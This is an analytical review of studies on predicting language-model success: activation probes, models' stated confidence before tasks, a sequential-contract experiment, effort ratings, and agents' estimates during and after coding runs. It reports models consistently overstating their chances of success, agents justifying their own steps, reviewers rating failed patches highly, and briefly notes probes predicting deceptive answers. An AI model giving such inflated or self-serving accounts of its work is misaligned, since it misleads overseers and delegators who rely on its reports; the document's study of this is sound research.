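The study used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. It fitted each probe's direction on TriviaQA, then tested whether the probe could predict success on five other datasets: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities are in, Olympic gold medals, arithmetic problems such as 531 times 955, and GSM8K.

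They compared the probe with two alternatives. One was to ask the model for a percentage. The other was an assessor, a classifier that learns from the model's record of right and wrong answers but sees only the text of each question, in the form of an embedding (a numerical summary) from a separate OpenAI model. Averaged over the six models, the AUROCs were:

| | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
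|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Text-only assessor | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the assessor did better than the probe. A more flexible assessor, built from decision trees, averaged 0.86 and beat the probe for all six models. So anyone with thousands of graded questions of the right kind can predict a model's success well without access to its internals.

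The probe's advantage appeared when the type of question changed. The assessor had apparently learned which trivia topics each model was good at, which helped little with cities and not at all with sums, while the probe's direction remained useful for both. Although the probe did better on average, other methods beat it in a few cases. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on sums, compared with 0.84 for the probe, and the assessor beat the probe on medals for the Qwen 7B model.

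Some sets of questions yielded less general directions than TriviaQA did. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on the narrower sets, most of the directions were nearly perpendicular to one another, with cities and birth years the main exception. Some of these probes had probably learned cues that happened to accompany correct answers in one set.

No method predicted success on GSM8K well. Reading the trivia direction from the layer that worked best for GSM8K raised the AUROC only to between 0.55 and 0.68. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent correctness in arithmetic reasoning differently from correctness about facts. Results on sums were good, so numbers as such are not the obstacle. The set-up may be part of the explanation, because the example solutions in the prompt contained only a final number. The models had to solve multi-step word problems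 in one go, and they got between 11% and 44% right.

As with P(IK), the ranking of questions transferred better than the level of the scores. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities. But when the researchers used the cut-off between "will succeed" and "will fail" that they had set on trivia, accuracy on cities was 50%, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on cities.

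Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", although the prompt asked for an answer in a set format. The questions that drew this reply had the lowest scores, below those of questions the model answered incorrectly. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores. A. A. Milne's also had a high score, but the model's answer was off by ten years. The direction seems to track something like familiarity with the subject, and Darwin and Einstein would be familiar to any model.

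### Human difficulty and the model's own

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on math and programming problems and let the models write out their working. They used logistic regression, which chooses the weights that best separate successes from failures. When they trained and tested on GSM8K, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.78, depending on the model. Probes can therefore partly predict success on word problems before the attempt, even though a direction learned from trivia does not.

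Their main experiment used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a math competition for secondary-school students. Each problem has a difficulty rating based on how students did on it. The researchers trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict this rating and the other to predict the model's own success rate. They scored both by rank correlation, where 1 means the probe puts the problems in exactly the right order.

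The probes' predictions from the models' activations correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard the problems are for teenagers, but at only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates.

Part of this gap comes from measurement. The human ratings draw on many students, while the success rates of the largest model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, came from five attempts per problem, which leaves a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. Noise this large lowers the correlation even for a perfect probe. But the gap remained for the two Qwen math models, which made 50 attempts per problem. Their probes reached correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty, against 0.64 for the models' success. Human difficulty is also easier to predict from a problem's wording. A classifier that only counted the words in each problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and at most 0.47 for the models'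 success.

At every setting of GPT-OSS-20B, however, the probe trained on the model's own results separated the model's successes from its failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did, so the probe captured information about success that the ratings lack.

On programming tasks from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, the most predictable models were the weakest. Two small Qwen coding models solved 14% and 15% of the tasks within five attempts, and the probes predicted which ones with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90. GPT-OSS-20B solved 77% to 79%, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.71. The word-counting classifier also reached 0.86 and 0.84 for the two small models, so much of what made their results predictable was visible in the task descriptions. (The researchers chose test tasks by each model's release date, so the models did not all face the same ones.)

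### What long reasoning does to the signal

GPT-OSS-20B can reason at a low, medium or high setting before it answers, and higher settings mean longer reasoning. On the AMC problems, its accuracy rose from 60% at the low setting to 78% at medium and 84% at high, while the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.50 and then 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues also had the model answer each problem five times and trained probes to predict whether its most common answer would be right. The average AUROC of these probes on three math sets fell from 0.78 at the low setting to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The researchers conclude that long reasoning makes success harder to predict from the activations that precede the reasoning.

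The results for the separate test sets support a more modest version of this claim. The average covers the first three rows below.

| Test set | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 competition problems) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (1,319 word problems) | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30 hard competition problems) | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC (2,975 competition problems) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

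On the AIME set, the model solved 28 of the 30 problems at the high setting, so the AUROC of 0.375 depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. On MATH, the largest set, there is no decline. The AMC result is the best evidence for a real effect, because the set is large and the model still failed hundreds of its problems at the high setting.

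Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a more flexible probe, a small neural network, recovers much of the lost signal at the high setting, with an average AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This improvement also comes from the two AIME failures. On MATH and GSM8K, the flexible probe did worse than the linear one.

The signal may weaken because reasoning length comes to track how hard people find a problem more closely than how likely the model is to fail. At higher settings, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning got longer on problems that people find hard, including problems it solves reliably. Another possible reason is that long reasoning lets a model find and fix its mistakes. Success would then depend more on how the reasoning happens to go, which a probe that reads only the question cannot detect.

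In that case, reading the activations a little later should help. Two papers have tried this, with mixed results. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes on the start of the reasoning and found a signal of eventual correctness within the first few tokens. The researchers balanced their samples by difficulty, since a probe that only recognized hard problems could otherwise seem to track the model's progress. With that control, longer stretches of reasoning made little difference to the signal.

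*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) studied a related outcome, whether the reasoning would reach a conclusion or loop until it ran out of tokens. After 150 tokens, a probe on the most informative of 28 layers had an AUROC of 0.608 ± 0.080. This is barely distinguishable from guessing, and choosing the best of 28 layers inflates the score.

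### What a working probe shows

A probe that predicts success shows that the activations contain information related to success. It doesn't show that the information is about this particular model, that the model uses it, or that the model would report it.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) used the activations of Qwen3.5-9B as it read a prompt to predict its average activation over the whole answer. After training on 500,000 prompts, the best forecasts explained almost 90% of the variation between prompts in held-out conversations. The forecasts also helped predict whether answers would show behaviors such as deception, though the researchers did not test them on correctness. A good deal about an answer is therefore settled before its first word. But activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answers of Qwen3.5 and of Google's Gemma 4 nearly as well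 as those models' own activations did. The forecasts must therefore have relied mostly on information from the prompt, in a form that several models share. A correctness probe could also rely mostly on such shared information.

Testing whether a model uses the information requires changing its activations and observing the effect. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues didn't do this with their direction, so the low scores of the "I don't know" replies are only correlational evidence. They cite such an experiment by Ferrando and colleagues, who found directions in smaller models that mark whether the model recognizes a person or thing. Pushing the activations along those directions made a model refuse questions or invent answers, which is good evidence that the model was using that information.

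A probe can also read information that no longer affects the model's answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning influenced its final answer. On GSM8K, the influence was largely gone after the fifth of six steps. The activations in the later steps still followed the logic of the problem as closely as those in the earlier steps, so a probe on the later steps could have succeeded by reading information that no longer mattered to the answer.

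The probe on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.88 on cities, compared with 0.69 for the percentages the model stated. The model evidently held information that its stated confidence did not convey. The comparison favors the probe somewhat, because the probe had learned from thousands of graded answers and the model got no feedback before it stated a number. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) more cleanly separates the information a model holds from what it can report. The researchers insert one of nine sentences into a model's activations, so they know what information is there. They measure how often a probe identifies the sentence and how often the model picks it from a list.

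The difference between the information a model contains and what it reports matters in practice because probes require access to the model's activations. People who use a commercial model over the internet normally don't have that access, so they can rely only on the model's output.

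## Estimates stated before a task is attempted

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask how likely it is to succeed at a task. To study these estimates, researchers show the model a task, tell it not to start, and ask for a probability of success. In a separate conversation, they give the same model the same task and grade the result. They then compare estimates with outcomes over many tasks.

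The method needs no training data, but when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested it on six open models, the stated percentages were mostly poor predictors of success. Other studies have tested more capable models, reworded the question, or asked about longer tasks.

### Solving the task while estimating

An instruction not to solve the task is hard to enforce. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often hidden from the user, before it replies. If the task is a short Python function, the model can write and check the whole function there before it gives its estimate.

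If a model attempts a task in hidden reasoning before estimating its chance of success, its estimate is a judgement of a particular draft rather than a forecast. That makes it closer to P(True), the probability that a given answer is correct, than to P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. Such an estimate is easy to mistake for self-knowledge, because when a model nearly always solves a task or nearly always fails it, the result of one attempt predicts the next well. It also takes about as much computation as the task itself, so a delegator can't use it to decide whether the work is worth starting.

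Barkan and colleagues avoided the problem by setting the reasoning budget of such models to zero, which forced them to reply at once. They call this a significant limitation, because their results then describe reasoning models with their reasoning turned off. The alternative is to choose tasks that can't be finished by thinking alone, such as repairs that require running commands and reading files. A model can still plan such a repair before it gives an estimate, but it can't find out whether the plan works. Barkan and colleagues took this approach in a third experiment, which followed models through long tasks.

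### Forecasts for 1,140 programming tasks

Their first experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that each specify a function's inputs, its outputs and the libraries it should use. The researchers warned the models that failing a task they had predicted they could solve would be "a very costly mistake", and asked them to estimate their chance of success in a single attempt. They chose this wording to encourage careful estimates without directly telling the models to avoid overconfidence.

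The study tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. Every model was overconfident, with an average estimate higher than its actual success rate. Most of the models still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

Barkan and colleagues then ordered the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks of programming and knowledge. In the Claude family, each more capable model was less overconfident than the one before it, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. But most of the Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude family's AUROC was rising from a low starting point. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from autumn 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

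The researchers had no human programmers to compare with, so they cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and models predicted their own results on trivia and on interpreting hand-drawn pictures. The models usually told their successes from their failures at least as well as people did, and their AUROCs were similar to those on BigCodeBench. Weak self-prediction may therefore be normal for people too, although nobody has shown this for programming.

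### Nine contracts in a row

To test whether overconfident models learn from their failures, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one BigCodeBench task. The model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined the contract. It earned $1 for a correct solution to an accepted task and lost $1 for an incorrect one. The researchers kept all earlier contracts, submissions and results in the conversation, and instructed the model to treat past failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

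The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each place in the series could hold a task of either kind, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible patterns, and each model went through all of them once. (GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got a slightly modified set.) Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and the expected profit on a contract is:

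> expected profit = ½ · P(accept | solvable) − ½ · P(accept | unsolvable)

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every contract, declines every contract, or decides by coin toss. A perfect forecaster earns 50 cents per contract.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, the rate of a perfect forecaster, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 had the same experience but went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed near zero. However, Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at telling apart the tasks it would complete and the tasks it would fail, as measured by AUROC, while GPT-4.1 improved slightly.

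This is possible because profit depends on both a model's cut-off and how well it ranks the tasks. Model B, for example, stated 90% for the four tasks it solved and 80% for the six it failed. With a cut-off of 50%, it would accept all ten tasks and lose $2. With a cut-off of 85%, it would accept only the four it solved and earn $4. Its estimates, and so its AUROC, are the same in both cases. A higher cut-off can't help a model that ranks tasks at random, so Sonnet 3.5 must have had some useful discrimination from the start that it wasn't using.

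The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, with only slight gains in AUROC. Opus 4, a larger Claude model, did worse than all the Sonnet models, and the AUROC of several small models fell as the contracts went on. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Average estimates were still above 50% on the ninth contract, even though half of the tasks were impossible for the models. However, the models got no feedback on the contracts they declined, which limited what they could learn.

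The mix of tasks also made discrimination easier than in ordinary work. It left out every task that some models solve and others fail, so a forecaster who knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have earned the full 50 cents.

#### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues found that the models' bad decisions came mostly from bad estimates, rather than from a failure to act on good ones. For each model, they looked for a cut-off in estimated chance of success, with the model accepting contracts above it and declining those below it. They let the cut-off vary with the money the model had made so far. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions.

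The cut-off also reveals how a model weighs losses against gains. Let w be its current profit, u the value it places on money, and p the estimate at which it is indifferent between accepting and declining. Then:

> p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

A model that values every dollar equally has a cut-off of 50%. At a cut-off of p, a dollar lost counts p / (1 − p) times as much as a dollar gained, so at 80% losses count four times as much. All the models' cut-offs implied some risk aversion. When the cut-off is high, a small drop in the estimates can push many contracts below it, which is how Sonnet 3.5 could decline far more contracts while lowering its estimates only a little.

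A high cut-off could have other explanations. The researchers had told the models to decline any contract they were not confident about, so the models may have been following that instruction. A model might also act on a lower probability than the one it states. If tasks marked 80% succeed only half of the time, 80% is the right cut-off for a risk-neutral decision-maker. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same line of text, so some of the agreement between the two may come from the format. The experiment shows that the stated estimates predict the models' decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the models base their decisions on them.

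### Asking about effort instead of confidence

If models overstate their chances of success, asking them a different question might be more useful. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) drew on a psychological theory that divides people's assessments of a situation into several dimensions. They had 12 models rate each task from 1 to 10 on seven scales: effort, ability, understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem, relevance to goals, and confidence. The 38 tasks ranged from coding to moral reasoning. The "standard" tasks came from BIG-Bench, an older collection, and the "hard" ones came from newer benchmarks where current models still often fail.

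In the main experiment the models gave these ratings after answering. Effort and ability usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did. Using each model's best scale instead of confidence raised AUROC by these averages, in percentage points:

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| Open models | 8.4 | 8.9 |

These gains are somewhat inflated because confidence is one of the seven scales, so the best scale can never do worse than confidence. But effort was the best scale more often than any other, which chance alone would not explain. It was most useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on factual recall. This makes sense because a model can recall a wrong fact as easily as a right one. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings, especially on hard tasks.

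Asking about ability or effort could work as well as more elaborate ways of asking for confidence. On a subset of the tasks, GPT 5.2 mini's ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, the same as its confidence when the researchers asked for four candidate answers with a confidence for each.

A rating given after an answer can reflect how the work went, so these results don't show that effort ratings can predict success in advance. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested that separately, on the hard tasks only. Six models gave their ratings first and then chose whether to answer or abstain. Each model went through four versions of the test, in which it rated only its confidence, only the effort required, only its ability, or all three. The researchers measured actual success in a separate run in which the models had to answer every task.

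They scored the ratings by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. To compute it, they sorted the questions from most to least promising, found the model's accuracy on the top 1%, the top 2% and so on up to all of them, and averaged these accuracies. Sorting at random gives the model's overall accuracy, shown in the first row below. The last row is a rough estimate of the score for sorting questions only by benchmark, calculated from each model's accuracy on the nine benchmarks and their approximate sizes.

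| | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3 30B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Confidence | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Effort | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Ability | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| All three, averaged | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
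| Benchmark only (rough) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

When models gave their ratings before attempting the task, effort ratings clearly outperformed confidence ratings for only two models, Gemini and Llama. The advantage of effort ratings therefore depends largely on the model having already done the work. The average of the three ratings did best for four of the six models. Some of that gain may come simply from breaking ties, because many questions get the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10 and averaging three ratings separates them.

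All the ratings do well compared with a random order, but the last row, which sorts questions by benchmark label, is a fairer comparison. GPT 5.2 mini answered 74% of the causal reasoning questions correctly and only 9% of the hardest science questions. Anyone who knew this could sort the questions almost as well as the model's own ratings did. Confidence alone did better than the benchmark label only for Claude and Qwen. The average of the three ratings did better than the label for all six models, usually by a small margin.

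Qwen's score may also be partly due to the model solving the tasks while estimating its success. It is a reasoning variant, so it could have reached an answer before writing any rating, regardless of the order of the items in its reply.

### Forecasts for tasks in a terminal

It is harder for a model to secretly solve a task while estimating its chances of success if the task requires it to act. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models for forecasts on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. The models saw only the task description and had no access to the terminal. The researchers averaged five estimates per task, then had each model attempt each task 32 times so that they could compare the forecasts with success rates rather than single results.

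The experiments used two small models that can run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and one very large open model, GLM-5.2. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. The models were tested on two benchmarks: TBLite, which has 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones.

| | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: average estimate | Terminal-Bench: success rate | Terminal-Bench: average estimate |
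|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

All three models were overconfident, and the weakest was the most overconfident by far. Their average estimates differed much less than their success rates did. On TBLite, Tmax-9B's overconfidence was 16 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's, but 13 of those points came from solving more tasks and 3 from lower estimates.

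When the models moved from TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench, their average estimates fell nearly as much as their success rates, so overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. An error this consistent is easy to correct. Subtracting Tmax-9B's overconfidence on TBLite from its estimates on Terminal-Bench would have brought their average to within a few points of its actual success rate.

It is less clear whether the models can tell which tasks they will solve. Suvarna and colleagues report Brier scores on TBLite of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models, and conclude that small models are worse calibrated. The scores support that conclusion, but each model would have scored better by always stating its overall success rate, with Brier scores of 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from all its estimates lowers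 its Brier score by the square of that overconfidence. This brings the scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, close to the scores from stating the success rate every time. Most of GLM-5.2's lead therefore comes from lower overconfidence and a more favorable success rate. A fuller recalibration might show that the models distinguish tasks better than this, but the study does not report AUROCs.

The estimates are more accurate on some tasks than on others. On a task involving the machine-learning tool MLflow, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On a task involving authentication for a web connection, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

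A forecast from the task description alone also leaves out the effect of the software that passes an agent's commands to the terminal and returns the output. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43% on TBLite with one such program and 25% with another. The forecasting prompt mentioned only "a terminal environment", so no single estimate could have been right for both.

### Rating one's skill at a whole task

People who plan to use a model on thousands of similar cases may want a single estimate of how well it will do overall. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, studied tasks in which a model reads a row of data about a person or event and predicts something unknown, such as whether a survey respondent has diabetes. The model gives each row a risk score, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. AUROC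 shows how well these scores separate people who have diabetes from people who don't, so here it measures the model's competence at the task rather than its ability to predict its own success.

The researchers gave four models a description of each of 31 datasets and the fact to be predicted. They asked each model to predict its own AUROC and to rate itself on scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 1. For the three smaller models, none of these self-assessments were related to performance. GPT-4o's self-ratings correlated somewhat with its results. GPT-4o also predicted the facts best, with an average AUROC of 0.77 compared with 0.66 to 0.72 for the others. All four models are now old. Because only one showed any ability to rate itself, the study can't establish that this ability comes with general capability.

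Part of the difficulty is that a model's performance is hard to predict from a task's subject. When Ren and colleagues had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, results varied widely within each dataset. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in AUROC. A model could predict one fact about a group of people very well and another no better than chance, so even a correct judgment that it was "good with medical data" would not have helped much to predict its success on a particular task.

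The spread of a model's risk scores was a better guide to its performance, and the researchers could measure it by running the model on the rows, without any correct answers. It explained 60.5% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC across the datasets and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, more than any other simple measure they tried. A model with no useful information tends to give every row a similar score. Over a larger collection of 316 tasks, GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.72, but it was 0.84 on the tasks where its scores were most spread out.

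A model can give widely varying scores and still be wrong, so the spread is not always a reliable sign of competence. Measuring it also requires the model to do the task on a sample of cases first, so it isn't strictly a forecast. This is practical for rows in a table, where each prediction takes a moment and only the correct answers are hard to get, but it would defeat the purpose for an agent task that takes hours.

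The same data are relevant to claim (b), that a model predicts itself better on the kinds of task where it performs better. Ren and colleagues treated a risk score near 0% or 100% as a confident prediction and one near 50% as a doubtful one. AUROCs for how well this confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 across tasks, and were highest where the model was good at the task. This fits claim (b), but some of the correlation is built into the measure. If a model's risk scores are unrelated to who has diabetes, for example, their distance from 50% can hardly show which of its predictions are right.

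## Estimates made during and after an agent's run

In the two main experiments that compared them, most estimates made during or after an agent's run were either slightly more accurate than forecasts made beforehand or less accurate, even though the later estimates could draw on more evidence.

### What a long run adds

Small chances of error add up over a long task. If a task needs 50 steps and each has a 98% chance of going right, the chance that they all do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An estimate based only on the latest step would still be 98%. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, use a chain of subgoals to explain why confidence in the last step often overstates the chance that the whole run succeeds.

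The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. Agents can often do this because the environment gives them feedback, such as a failed test or an error message. But the feedback can also mislead, since a command may run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

Late in a run, the model is also reading a long history of its own reasoning, much of which supports the approach it took. It is likely to find the result plausible for the same reason that models have difficulty rejecting their own wrong answers.

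New evidence should change forecasts in a particular way. Suppose 35% of a model's runs succeed. If its estimates are calibrated throughout, they average 35% before the first step, halfway through and at the end:

> mean over runs of P(success | record up to step t) = b, for every t

Here b is the base rate. Estimates should rise for runs that will succeed and drop for runs that will fail, while the average stays the same. A steady rise or fall in the average therefore means the estimates are miscalibrated at some point in the run.

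### When the working agent reports on itself

Barkan and colleagues tested models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a code repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and this was rarely too few. It estimated its chance of resolving the issue after each call, and once more after submitting its work. The researchers told it that they were testing the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

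The researchers tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT 5.1 with and without reasoning as two. They left reasoning on, unlike in their first two experiments.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models became familiar with each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Every model was overconfident on average.

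For the Sonnet models, discrimination (AUROC) rose in the early steps and later fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on the tasks they went on to fail, so the gap between the two widened and then narrowed. For the OpenAI models, AUROC rose during the run, except for GPT 5.1 with reasoning. Only four of the ten models gave significantly better estimates after submission than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT 5.1 without reasoning.

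Several Sonnet models regained some ability to tell their successes from their failures at the very end, when the researchers told them testing was about to start and asked whether their edits had resolved the issue. The models had learned nothing new about the code since their previous estimate, so the change of question must have helped.

Barkan and colleagues also expected reasoning models to do better, on the theory that training rewards these models for noticing errors and changing course. But the reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination.

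### When a separate copy reads the record

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which a fix changes 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, attempted the tasks. Separate agents running the same model as the working agent then estimated the chance of success from the repository alone, from the record of a quarter, half or three-quarters of the run, or from the finished patch. These agents could read files but not run code, so they couldn't test whether a patch worked.

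The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets. Some averages are sums of rounded figures and may be off by a point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the run | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
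| Three-quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, told to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Nearly all the average estimates are far too high. The Brier scores for estimates made before and after the run range from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than each model would have got by always stating its actual success rate (0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude). Gemini's estimates before the run were so close to 100% that they left almost no room to distinguish harder tasks from easier ones.

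For all three models, the estimate made before the run had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review of the finished patch, although the reviewer had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues call this suggestive, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the run (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 in the review (0.46 to 0.70), and Claude's intervals are just as wide. If neither estimate were better, three independent comparisons would still all favor the same one a quarter of the time, and these three aren't independent, because the models worked on the same tasks. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't detectably help.

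The researchers think that reviewers of a finished patch focus on how reasonable it looks rather than how hard the task is. For a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success before the run because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting without being able to look it up. The patch failed, but its reviewer had given it an 82% chance of success because its logic "seems sound".

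The estimates could also be high because models favour their own work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT's estimates were 23 percentage points higher for its own patches than for Gemini's. But Gemini's estimates were 19 points higher for GPT's patches than for its own, and estimates were too high in every combination, so favouritism can't be the main explanation.

#### Doubt that doesn't track failure

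During the run, the average estimate fell from one checkpoint to the next for all three models, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The estimate fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, so the engineer's case, in which it rose while the agent worked, is unusual.

Average confidence in successful runs stayed within five points of the average in failed runs throughout, so a drop in confidence was not a useful warning of failure. Claude's estimates fell a little further in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes this could be chance.

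The fall in estimates still improved calibration. GPT's expected calibration error dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. When estimates start far too high, any downward drift makes them more accurate on average, even if the drift is unrelated to how the run is going. A supervisor who stopped every run whose estimate fell below some cut-off would have stopped successful and failing runs at about the same rate.

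#### Looking for bugs

In the last row of the table, the reviewer had instructions to look for bugs and gaps before giving an estimate. Another patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

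Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered overconfidence for all three models, at about twice the cost per patch ($0.52 against $0.23). The reviewer might find real faults, which would lower its estimates mainly for patches that fail, or the instruction might simply lower its estimates for all patches.

Kaddour and colleagues separated the two by measuring how far the estimates fell for good and bad patches. GPT's fell by 11 points for patches that passed and 12 for patches that failed, so the instruction lowered them by a nearly constant amount and did not improve GPT's AUROC. Ordinary recalibration reduced the standard review's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug-hunting. This is a limited achievement, since a reviewer who always said 35% would also be well calibrated.

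The instruction may have helped the other two models find real faults. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failing patches and 5 for passing ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. The difference between failing and passing patches is not statistically significant for either model on this sample (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

Taking the lower of the estimates before and after the run improved calibration for GPT and Claude, and the researchers infer that the more cautious estimate is usually right. But taking the higher one gave better discrimination for both, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for the lower one, so the lower estimate probably improved calibration just because it was lower.

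### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in the other

Confidence rose during the run for the Sonnet models in one experiment and fell for all three models in the other. The most obvious difference between the experiments is who made the estimate.

In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the working agent assessed itself in the same conversation in which it had chosen and explained each step. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, suggests that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticizing it. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate copy that had made none of the choices read the record. Its prompt also asked whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, which encourages doubt.

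Neither study tested this explanation, and the timing of the estimates may matter as much. Barkan and colleagues carried a finished run's last estimate forward, so their average at the 60th call includes many runs that had ended long before. The other study's checkpoints all fall inside unfinished runs, and its estimates too jumped once the patch was complete, from 17% to 61% for Claude. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing finished work with unfinished work. The studies also used different models, tasks and prompts. Asking both the working agent and a fresh copy for estimates at the same points in the same runs would show how much depends on who makes the estimate.

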